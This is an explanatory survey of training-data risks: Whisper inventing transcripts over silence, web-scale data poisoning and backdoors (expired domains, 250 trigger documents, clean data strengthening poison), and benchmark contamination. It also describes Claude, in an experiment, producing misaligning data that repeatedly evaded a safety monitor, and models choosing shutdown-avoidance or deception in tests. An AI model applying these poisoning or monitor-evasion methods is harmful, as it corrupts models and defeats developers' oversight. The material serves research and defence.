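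The recogniser invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. The gap was slightly larger between people of similar age, sex, race and education. Pauses are a likely reason. Sound without speech took up 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that included all these factors, longer pauses and more words predicted invented text, and aphasia had no statistically significant effect of its own. In that model, the difference in pauses would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%, which explains only part of the gap between the groups.

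When the team repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips, probably because OpenAI had updated its service. Nine of the 12 were from speakers with aphasia. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable invented text on the same 187 clips. This suggests the fault was much worse in Whisper, but the team had selected these clips because Whisper failed on them, and other systems might fail on different ones.

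Such errors are worrying in hospitals, where many patients speak with long pauses. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2024) found that medical centres were rushing to adopt Whisper-based tools to transcribe consultations, even though OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told the reporters that Whisper made up text, which could include imaginary medical treatments. The interviews do not establish how often invented text enters medical records. An invented treatment is also harder to notice than a misheard word, because a reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but a fluent false sentence may give no sign of error.

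### Why a low error rate can hide the fault

The standard measure, the word error rate, has this formula:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ (words in the reference transcript)

Word error rate cannot be calculated for a recording with no speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript. Benchmarks such as LibriSpeech avoid this problem by using only clips in which someone is speaking. Even on those clips, occasional invented words barely change the average. If 1% of clips gained ten invented words each, and the average clip had 15 real words, the word error rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

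Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper on audio with and without speech. The large-v3 version had a word error rate of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, but it wrote words on 26 of 42 clips (61.9%) containing only faint room noise. It also wrote words on 97.0% of 600 music clips, some of which may have contained singing, and on 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech. If a bare full stop counts as output, it wrote something on every one of these clips. The room-noise sample is so small that a difference of one or two clips between models means little.

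These rates depend on the sounds, the settings and the definition of an error. Zolkepli ran the models without the retries that OpenAI's software makes when an output looks doubtful. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded outputs for which Whisper gave the no-speech marker a probability above 0.6. The same large-v3 model still wrote text for 44.25% of environmental sounds, 76.08% of city sounds and 21.35% of clips from a third collection.

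To find out where failures occur in ordinary recordings, Zolkepli searched several collections for two signs of trouble: a token repeated at least six times in a row, or words written where a separate speech detector found no voice. The results, per 8,000 clips from each collection, varied enormously:

| Collection | Kind of audio | Clips with failures |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube, not cut to speech | 54.70% |
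| AMI | Meetings with distant microphones | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 0.41% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speech | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, clean part | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, but GigaSpeech includes only the stretches with speech, which excludes most of the audio that could reveal invented sentences. The comparison is inexact because the two collections contain different recordings and AudioSet has more background noise. The automatic search could also flag a correct transcript as invented if the detector missed faint speech, but these errors are unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold difference. Someone who tests Whisper on speech-only clips and then uses it on whole recordings will see failures that the test was unlikely to show.

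### Filters around the model

The simplest remedy is to filter Whisper's input or output without changing the model. One such filter deletes phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Whisper often invents the same phrases, and on real audio without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in Zolkepli's list of 40,891 phrases. But such lists miss new phrases and can delete a "thank you" that someone actually said. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested a shorter list, which reduced the average rate of invented text on their three sound collections only from 47.2% to 44.1%.

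A speech detector works better. WhisperX, which removes stretches without speech before Whisper receives the recording, had an average rate of 5.24% on the same collections. It did not reject any LibriSpeech clips, and its word error rate there was lower than Whisper's. However, it adds a second model that can make its own mistakes, and Wagner and colleagues say this method of cutting up recordings is not robust in noisy places. Zolkepli adds that some popular software for running Whisper leaves out OpenAI's own filters, so a developer who switches to it may lose them without noticing.

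### Training the model to write nothing

A more fundamental remedy is to train Whisper further on sounds without speech, with an empty transcript as the correct answer. Wagner and colleagues used such clips for 1% of their training examples. The resulting model wrote nothing harmful on the clips where Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text, though it got stuck repeating text on 10 recordings. Deleting words with implausibly short durations removed these repetitions.

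Too much training on clips without speech can make a model ignore real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of large-v3-turbo, a smaller Whisper model. The Malay version's developers had added many clips without speech to its training data, and it wrote words for 16.7% of the silent test clips, compared with 59.5% for the original turbo model. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper tends to invent, the Malay model transcribed only 41.1% of them correctly, compared with 68.0% for the original turbo model and 69.8% for large-v3. The Malay model also wrote nothing for 58% of clips that contained a repeated word or phrase. Its specialisation in Malay may explain some of these losses, especially in other languages.

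Zolkepli therefore ran a more controlled experiment with large-v3, training 33 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same settings and were trained on clips without speech and some ordinary speech, but only one was also trained on 22,845 synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper often invents. That model was given "thank you for watching" as the correct transcript when someone said it and an empty transcript when nobody spoke.

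With the recordings, the model wrote words on fewer real clips without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs, and it recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The table includes both models from the pair with the best overall result, along with the models described above:

| Model | Wrote words on real clips without speech | Recovered spoken phrases | LibriSpeech word error rate | Average character error rate, 58 languages |
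|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| large-v3-turbo | 100% | 68.0% | 3.5% | 51.1% |
| Malay version of turbo | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 168.1% |
| large-v3, further training without the spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| large-v3, further training with the spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because added characters count as errors. The model in the last row also wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips. But the model in this pair without the spoken phrases invented less text on real audio, and both models slightly exceeded the 4.0% LibriSpeech error rate that Zolkepli treated as acceptable. In the 30 pairs within this limit, adding the phrases always reduced invented text, but by less than in the best-known examples of models that invent little text.

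The gain in recovered phrases may also be smaller in practice, since the training and test phrases were both synthetic speech. All the retrained models did worse than large-v3 across the 58 languages, even when their English scores hardly changed. A developer who checked only LibriSpeech would have missed this decline.

### Changing the model's internal activity

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) tried to correct the parts of Whisper that seem to produce the invented text. Three of the decoder's 20 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input, accounted for more than 75% of the inventions. Further training aimed at these three heads reduced the share of city-sound clips for which Whisper invented text from 99.97% to 15.51%, with almost no change in accuracy on LibriSpeech.

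Aparin and colleagues left the weights alone and changed the encoder's activity while it processed each clip. They first used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break that activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then found the features that best distinguished clips on which Whisper invented text from clips it correctly rejected. Their method adjusts these features as follows:

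new value = old value + α × direction × typical value

The direction is −1 for a feature associated with invented text, +1 for one associated with correct rejection, and 0 for all others. The number α sets the strength of the change. Adjusting ten features at each of two layers of large-v3 reduced the rate of invented text on sounds without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%.

Accuracy fell somewhat in English, where the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 2.11% to 3.70%. It fell far more in Chinese, where the character error rate on one test rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. Aparin and colleagues think this happened because the sparse autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech. Even without any adjustment, passing the encoder's activity through the autoencoder roughly doubled the error rate, on average across layers.

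Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead removed a few directions of activity from the decoder, and only when Whisper assigned some probability to there being no speech. This reduced invented text to an average of 4.09% on their three sound collections, slightly better than WhisperX. But the method wrongly rejected 2.86% of clean LibriSpeech clips and 1.40% of the harder ones, while WhisperX rejected none. Because a deleted sentence can matter as much as an invented one, they suggest keeping doubtful segments for a person to check.

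These results conflict on where the fault lies. *Calm-Whisper* changed attention heads in the decoder, while Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder. Zolkepli found that training only the attention components had little effect, but the model produced much less invented text when training also changed its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A change in one part of a network can compensate for a problem that begins in another, so a successful repair does not by itself identify the cause.

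### How later models can inherit the fault

Developers also use Whisper to produce training data. They run it on recordings without transcripts and train a new model to reproduce its output. They trained Distil-Whisper, a smaller version, and Kotoba-Whisper, a Japanese one, this way. According to Zolkepli, Nvidia's Granary collection also contains transcripts made by Whisper, and Nvidia used the collection to train the speech recognisers Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3.

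If developers keep the sentences Whisper invented, the student model learns them as correct transcripts, so developers usually filter out transcripts that look wrong. This may not be enough. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over a piece of music, deleting the whole example keeps the student from learning that mistake, but it also removes a clip that, with an empty transcript, could have taught the student when to write nothing. Most speech collections contain few clips without speech, so the student may have almost no such examples.

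The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper or the Nvidia models. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than the original Whisper on long recordings, so a student model does not always invent as much as its teacher. Nvidia also added audio without speech when it trained Canary. Replacing a deleted transcript with an empty one, after checking that the clip contains no speech, would give a student the missing examples.

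Whisper can affect a dataset even when people wrote all the transcripts. Wagner and colleagues wanted word-for-word transcripts for their model, so they removed recordings on which Whisper's output differed from the human transcript by more than 3% of characters. Such a filter removes recordings that people transcribed carelessly, but also recordings that people transcribed correctly and Whisper got wrong. LAION's CLIP filter has a similar side effect.

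Machine-made transcripts can also end up in the training data of general language models. Koenecke and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. Those reports do not show how many invented sentences remained in the training data, or whether they affected GPT-4's answers. Once a transcript is separated from its recording, a later filter cannot check it against the sound.

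## Can people change a model by what they put on the web?

Anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to a web-scraped dataset. Crawlers copy public pages without checking who wrote them or why, and later filters mostly assess language, format and style. Most of this influence is unintended. For example, Whisper seems to have learned its farewells from subtitles written by people who were not thinking about speech recognisers.

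In data poisoning, someone deliberately places material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A poisoner may need only a little text and can disguise it, whereas unintended influence usually involves far more text that nobody is trying to hide.

### Two ways into a dataset

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an outsider could get material into a widely used dataset. They examined ten datasets, including LAION-400M, and described two weaknesses.

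One attack affects datasets that consist of links to images. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and a new owner can change the images that the old links deliver. A developer who downloads the dataset years later may therefore receive different images from the ones its makers saw. Researchers calculated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. Earlier experiments had planted specific errors in models by altering about 0.01% of the data. However, those experiments assumed that the attacker could also change the captions, which the owner of a domain cannot do.

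The other weakness affects datasets that include periodic copies of sites anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do preserves it, and Wikipedia's copying schedule was predictable.

Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. The makers of a link dataset can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file, so download software can reject any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as a resized picture. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have time to review them.

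These remedies protect good material from later tampering but don't address pages that were already harmful when the crawler first found them. As of 2023, the team knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the strength of a poisoning attack depends on its share of the training data. Researchers used to describe attacks this way, which made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

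Researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a phrase, and the behaviour was to write gibberish after it. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked in models of every size, and the models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

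The smallest and largest models show why a fixed number matters more than a fixed share:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share of the training data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to be 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

As datasets grow, an attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. If the attack depended on the documents' share of the dataset, the larger model would require about 22 times as many, and growing datasets would offer some protection.

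A likely reason is that ordinary pages do not contain the trigger phrase, so training on them does little to change what the model learns from the poisoned documents about what should follow it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones they needed.

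The 250-document result comes from a narrow test. The poisoned models produced gibberish, which is easy to measure and mostly a nuisance, and more complex behaviours may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would first have to get through crawling and filtering. Olmo 3's developers used about one in 80 of the web documents they started with. If poisoned pages survived at that rate, an attacker would need about 20,000 to get 250 into the training data. This is a rough illustration, since many of the discarded documents were duplicates, and an attacker could write pages that resemble those the filters keep.

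The study also did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the safety training that chatbots receive later. Earlier research, which the team calls inconclusive, suggested that gibberish backdoors can survive such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In those experiments, extra clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data makes poisoning work better. They told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained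 on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

Lists of numbers can pass on a language from one model to another. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it seems to work only if both models start from the same weights. But the effect of clean data is more general. The team trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 examples of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and were wrongly labelled 7. The classifier then classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, this rose to 60.5%.

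The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model can link German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without any trace of German. That leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

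share of the trait passed on = 1 ÷ [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)]

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone pass on about 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, but adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The formula does not account for some experiments in which a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

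The effect can also involve harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When the model was given that instruction again, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions expressed harmful aims or advice, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the training data was reward-hacking examples and the rest was ordinary answers. With a normal instruction it was 4.5%, so a routine test would have missed the change.

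In these experiments, the team mostly fine-tuned small models and did not test initial training on web data. Still, the results suggest that a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data and sees no effect cannot conclude that the batch will be harmless when combined with the rest of the dataset.

### What screening and later training can catch

Developers commonly screen training data with a classifier that reads each example and flags harmful content. This works well for openly harmful text. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied two such classifiers to samples from several datasets. The classifiers flagged 75.8% and 95.5% of the bad medical advice, and even more of the risky financial advice, but neither flagged more than 2.25% of any dataset of false facts. The false facts came in two versions. Only one version made a model misaligned, but the classifiers' results for the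 two were indistinguishable.

Screening is even weaker against an attacker who can repeatedly test data against it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could try its data against the monitor repeatedly and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment shows what an attacker with this access could achieve, but a stranger on the web would not normally have it, and Anthropic has other defences.

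Training data can have a harmful influence even when no one is attacking the model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that gave unsafe answers after fine-tuning on examples that were appropriate in their original context. One possible response is to remove examples based on their estimated effect on the model's weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports preparing 939,343 examples for this kind of analysis in about an hour on eight graphics processors, but Olmo 3's training data has more than 3,000 times as many web documents.

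Removing duplicates stops the cruder tactic of publishing the same text on thousands of pages. It would probably have done little against the 250 documents, because each combined a different piece of ordinary text with its own random gibberish, and they shared only the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test this defence.

In tests, later training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. Safety training may also miss a backdoor, because it corrects behaviour that appears during training, and the backdoor behaviour may never appear if nobody knows the trigger.

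### Machine-written pages

The largest unintended change to the web in recent years is the spread of text written by language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the best current measurement, estimates that about one in four crawlable pages (22.9% to 24.4%) contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate corrects for errors by the detection software, which flagged a substantial amount of text as AI even before chatbots were widely available.

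Other figures differ, partly because they measure different things. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026 (Chavda, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release in November 2022, the share was more than a third (The Next Web, 2026). The company Graphite studied only articles and found that about half of new ones were mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

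Researchers disagree about whether this harms later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the text eventually degenerated, which they called model collapse. A model trained on a finite sample misses some rare cases, so its output contains fewer of them, and the next model has fewer to learn from.

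Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the web does not work this way, because new text joins the old text instead of replacing it. They compared the two situations in a simple mathematical setting, linear regression, where e is the error after the first round of training:

error after k rounds, if new data replaces old = k × e

error after k rounds, if new data joins old = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × e

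After ten rounds, the error is 10e in the first case and about 1.55e in the second. In the second case, it never exceeds about 1.65e, no matter how many rounds follow. Their experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when the original data remained.

The second case is closer to how developers work, since they can still use crawls from before 2022. That makes outright collapse unlikely, but the bound is on average error and doesn't rule out large errors on rare subjects. Old crawls also contain nothing about recent events, so a model may have to learn about those from pages that repeat an earlier model's mistakes, much as a speech recogniser trained on Whisper's transcripts can inherit their invented sentences.

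### Does writing about dangerous AI produce it?

The web also contains a lot of text about AI, from discussions of films about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive their developers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will learn that AIs behave this way and do the same.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that differed only in its content about AI. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a supervisor. Some scenarios closely matched the artificial documents the team had added to the training data. Others came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents about them.

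| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that ordinary online text about AI affects models. The comparison is imperfect because the filter removed about 9% of the initial training data, including stories about other menacing non-human characters, and the team replaced it with repeats of other pages.

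Adding text about misbehaving AI had a much weaker effect than adding text about well-behaved AI, and it had no effect on the textbook scenarios. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so even the 51% rate does not show a preference for misbehaviour. The drop in the last row is more impressive, but the added documents described AI systems making the right choice in situations like those in the test. Choosing the right answer from two options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task.

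The team then trained the models to act as assistants and tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on added text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to remove later. If so, people who publish warnings about AI are not necessarily making models worse.

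More extensive later training may have a greater effect than either kind of text. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2026 that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced harmful actions to zero in its tests of Claude as an agent.

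Later training can also undo good influences. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about an imaginary shipping world where AI dispatchers follow a charter when assigning crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the one the charter required, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions still endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed the difference.

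## How do test questions get into training data, and how far do they raise scores?

A crawler that copies the public web also copies the test questions and answers that researchers publish there, so contamination is often unintentional. Contamination can raise a model's score on the test without making the model much better at other tasks.

### Routes into the data

The simplest way for test questions to get into training data is through the benchmark's own page. Researchers usually publish their questions and answers so that others can repeat the results, and a crawler can fetch that page like any other. Some researchers ask readers to help prevent this. For example, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GPQA*, which describes a test of very hard science questions, asks readers not to post examples online, even as images.

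A developer who excludes a benchmark's original page from training data may still collect its questions from copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people soon copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. The paper cites an audit of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge.

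Reworded test questions can also get into training data. Many developers now use language models to write part of that data, often based on existing questions. Most benchmarks come with a separate set of practice questions, and paraphrasing those is an accepted way to produce more training material. If test questions get mixed in with them, the model trains on reworded versions of the test questions too.

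A benchmark can be contaminated before it is published. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private clinical genomics test with questions written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports were already in ordinary web crawls, so a model could recall the answers from them. SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, is also built from public bug reports and their fixes. Similarly, if a question asks a model to predict which gene causes a disease, and the training data includes the later discovery, the model only has to remember it.

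Keeping the test private prevents only leaks of the questions themselves, not problems caused by the source material, later events, or training data full of very similar questions. Angulo and colleagues also describe models that find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web, which does not involve training data.

### Removing matches, and what gets through

Developers try to delete test questions from the training data before training, which they call decontamination. Usually, a program searches the data for every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each test question and removes the text that contains a match. Thirteen is a common choice because runs of that length seldom recur by chance, so the program deletes little unrelated text.

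The invented test question "A baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and sells 15 of them before noon. How many rolls are left?" has 20 words, so it contains eight runs of 13 words. A page that copies it word for word matches all eight. A training document might instead say, "By midday a bakery has sold 15 of the 24 rolls it baked at dawn. Find the number still on the shelf." The filter keeps this paraphrase, which has the same numbers and answer, because the two versions never share more than two words in a row. Changing only "sells" to "sold" in the original would also prevent an exact match, because "sells" is in all eight runs.

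The program also needs a correct list of tests to look for, because a test that is missing from the list stays in the data. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets* is one such list, and it specifies which part of each benchmark file contains the questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual filters miss. They paired test questions with equivalent examples from Olmo 3's training data, then applied several developers' filtering methods. Matching 13-word runs removed 6.09% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.10% for MBPP, which contains beginner's Python exercises. All the methods combined removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

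Stricter filters would also remove text that should stay in the training data. Matching shorter runs of text would catch more paraphrases but also flag common phrases in unrelated documents. A filter that compared meanings would also delete useful lessons, because some MBPP questions are ordinary exercises. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programming tutorials explain.

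### The arithmetic of a leak

A simple formula gives the effect on a score:

observed score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

If a share c of the test items appeared in the training data, and the model's accuracy is m on those items and a on the rest, its observed score is (1 − c)a + cm. If c is 0.2, a is 0.60 and m is 0.95, the observed score is 0.48 + 0.19 = 0.67. Without the leak the model would have scored 0.60, so the gain is 7 percentage points.

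The gain equals c × (m − a), so a leak raises the scores of weaker models more. For a model with an accuracy of 0.90 on unseen items, the same leak would add only 1 point. If both models had been trained on the same leaked questions, the gap between their scores would shrink from 30 points to 24.

Including test questions in the training data does not necessarily raise scores much. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's final stage of training. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Even if the copies caused the whole rise, accuracy would be only about 9 points higher on the copied puzzles than on the rest. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

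The formula also assumes that the seen questions are no easier than the others. This is often false, because people are more likely to copy and discuss easy or popular problems. Easier CodeForces problems, for example, were more likely to have an equivalent in Olmo 3's data. A model would probably do better on those problems even if it hadn't seen them, so comparing its accuracy on seen and unseen questions can exaggerate the effect of the leak.

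Outsiders rarely know c or m, but they can estimate a by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a private set of questions designed to match GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that accuracy on the new set was up to 13% lower, with Mistral's models among those affected. The method works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, because harder questions would also lower the scores of models that had not trained on the old ones.

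### Exact copies in small models

Researchers can measure the effect more directly by contaminating a model on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. The test has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had to write out a solution, whereas most earlier experiments of this kind had used multiple-choice questions.

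Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test problems scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum, but the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, no model got more than 0.04% right.

Even a single copy reduced the loss on the official solutions below the level that the team estimated a model that had not seen the test could reach with unlimited computing power. A model can therefore assign unusually high probabilities to a test's text long before its score improves.

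Several things weakened the effect on scores or on the loss:

- **More fresh text.** When the team trained contaminated models for longer on new web pages, their loss on the test solutions rose, while that of clean models fell.
- **More randomness.** Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At zero it always picks the likeliest. Raising it to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, to the level of clean models.
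- **Longer solutions.** In the largest model, after 316 copies, the same change in temperature reduced accuracy by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% for solutions of 400 tokens.
- **Training on practice problems.** Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice set lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, but raised it for those that had seen more, because they forgot some of the memorised solutions.

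Longer solutions are harder for a model to recite because it must get every token right. If it had a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each step, it would complete 100 tokens about 37% of the time and 400 tokens about 2% of the time. In practice, the chance of a correct next token often rose as the models went along, so the chance of reciting a whole solution fell more slowly with length.

The threshold of 100 copies probably does not apply to large commercial models. For the largest model in the experiment, 100 copies made up about 2% of all training text, which is far more than one benchmark would take up in a web crawl. But larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. The models tested were also too small to solve competition problems, while a more capable model might need to remember only part of a solution and could work out the rest.

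### Reworded questions and larger models

Soft contamination occurs when training data contains reworded or equivalent versions of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general version of the problem also qualifies. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's initial training data and all the data from its later training. They used software to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, then used a language model to judge whether they were equivalent. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems, but none for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries solved by logic.

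To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. They also gave it a related test as a control. The table shows the main results, with one type of rewording for each benchmark:

| Extra training | Practised half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
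| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: same logic, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: reworded | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The simple formula doesn't account for this because it treats accuracy on unseen items as fixed. Comparing the two halves wouldn't have revealed the rise either, since they differed by less than a point. The formula was a better fit for exact copies of MBPP, which helped mainly with the copied questions. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered version lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

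The small MATH models, by contrast, lost their gains as soon as the wording changed. The difference probably has to do with ability. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the MuSR mysteries, so extra examples could teach it how to approach that kind of puzzle, while the small models could do little except memorise.

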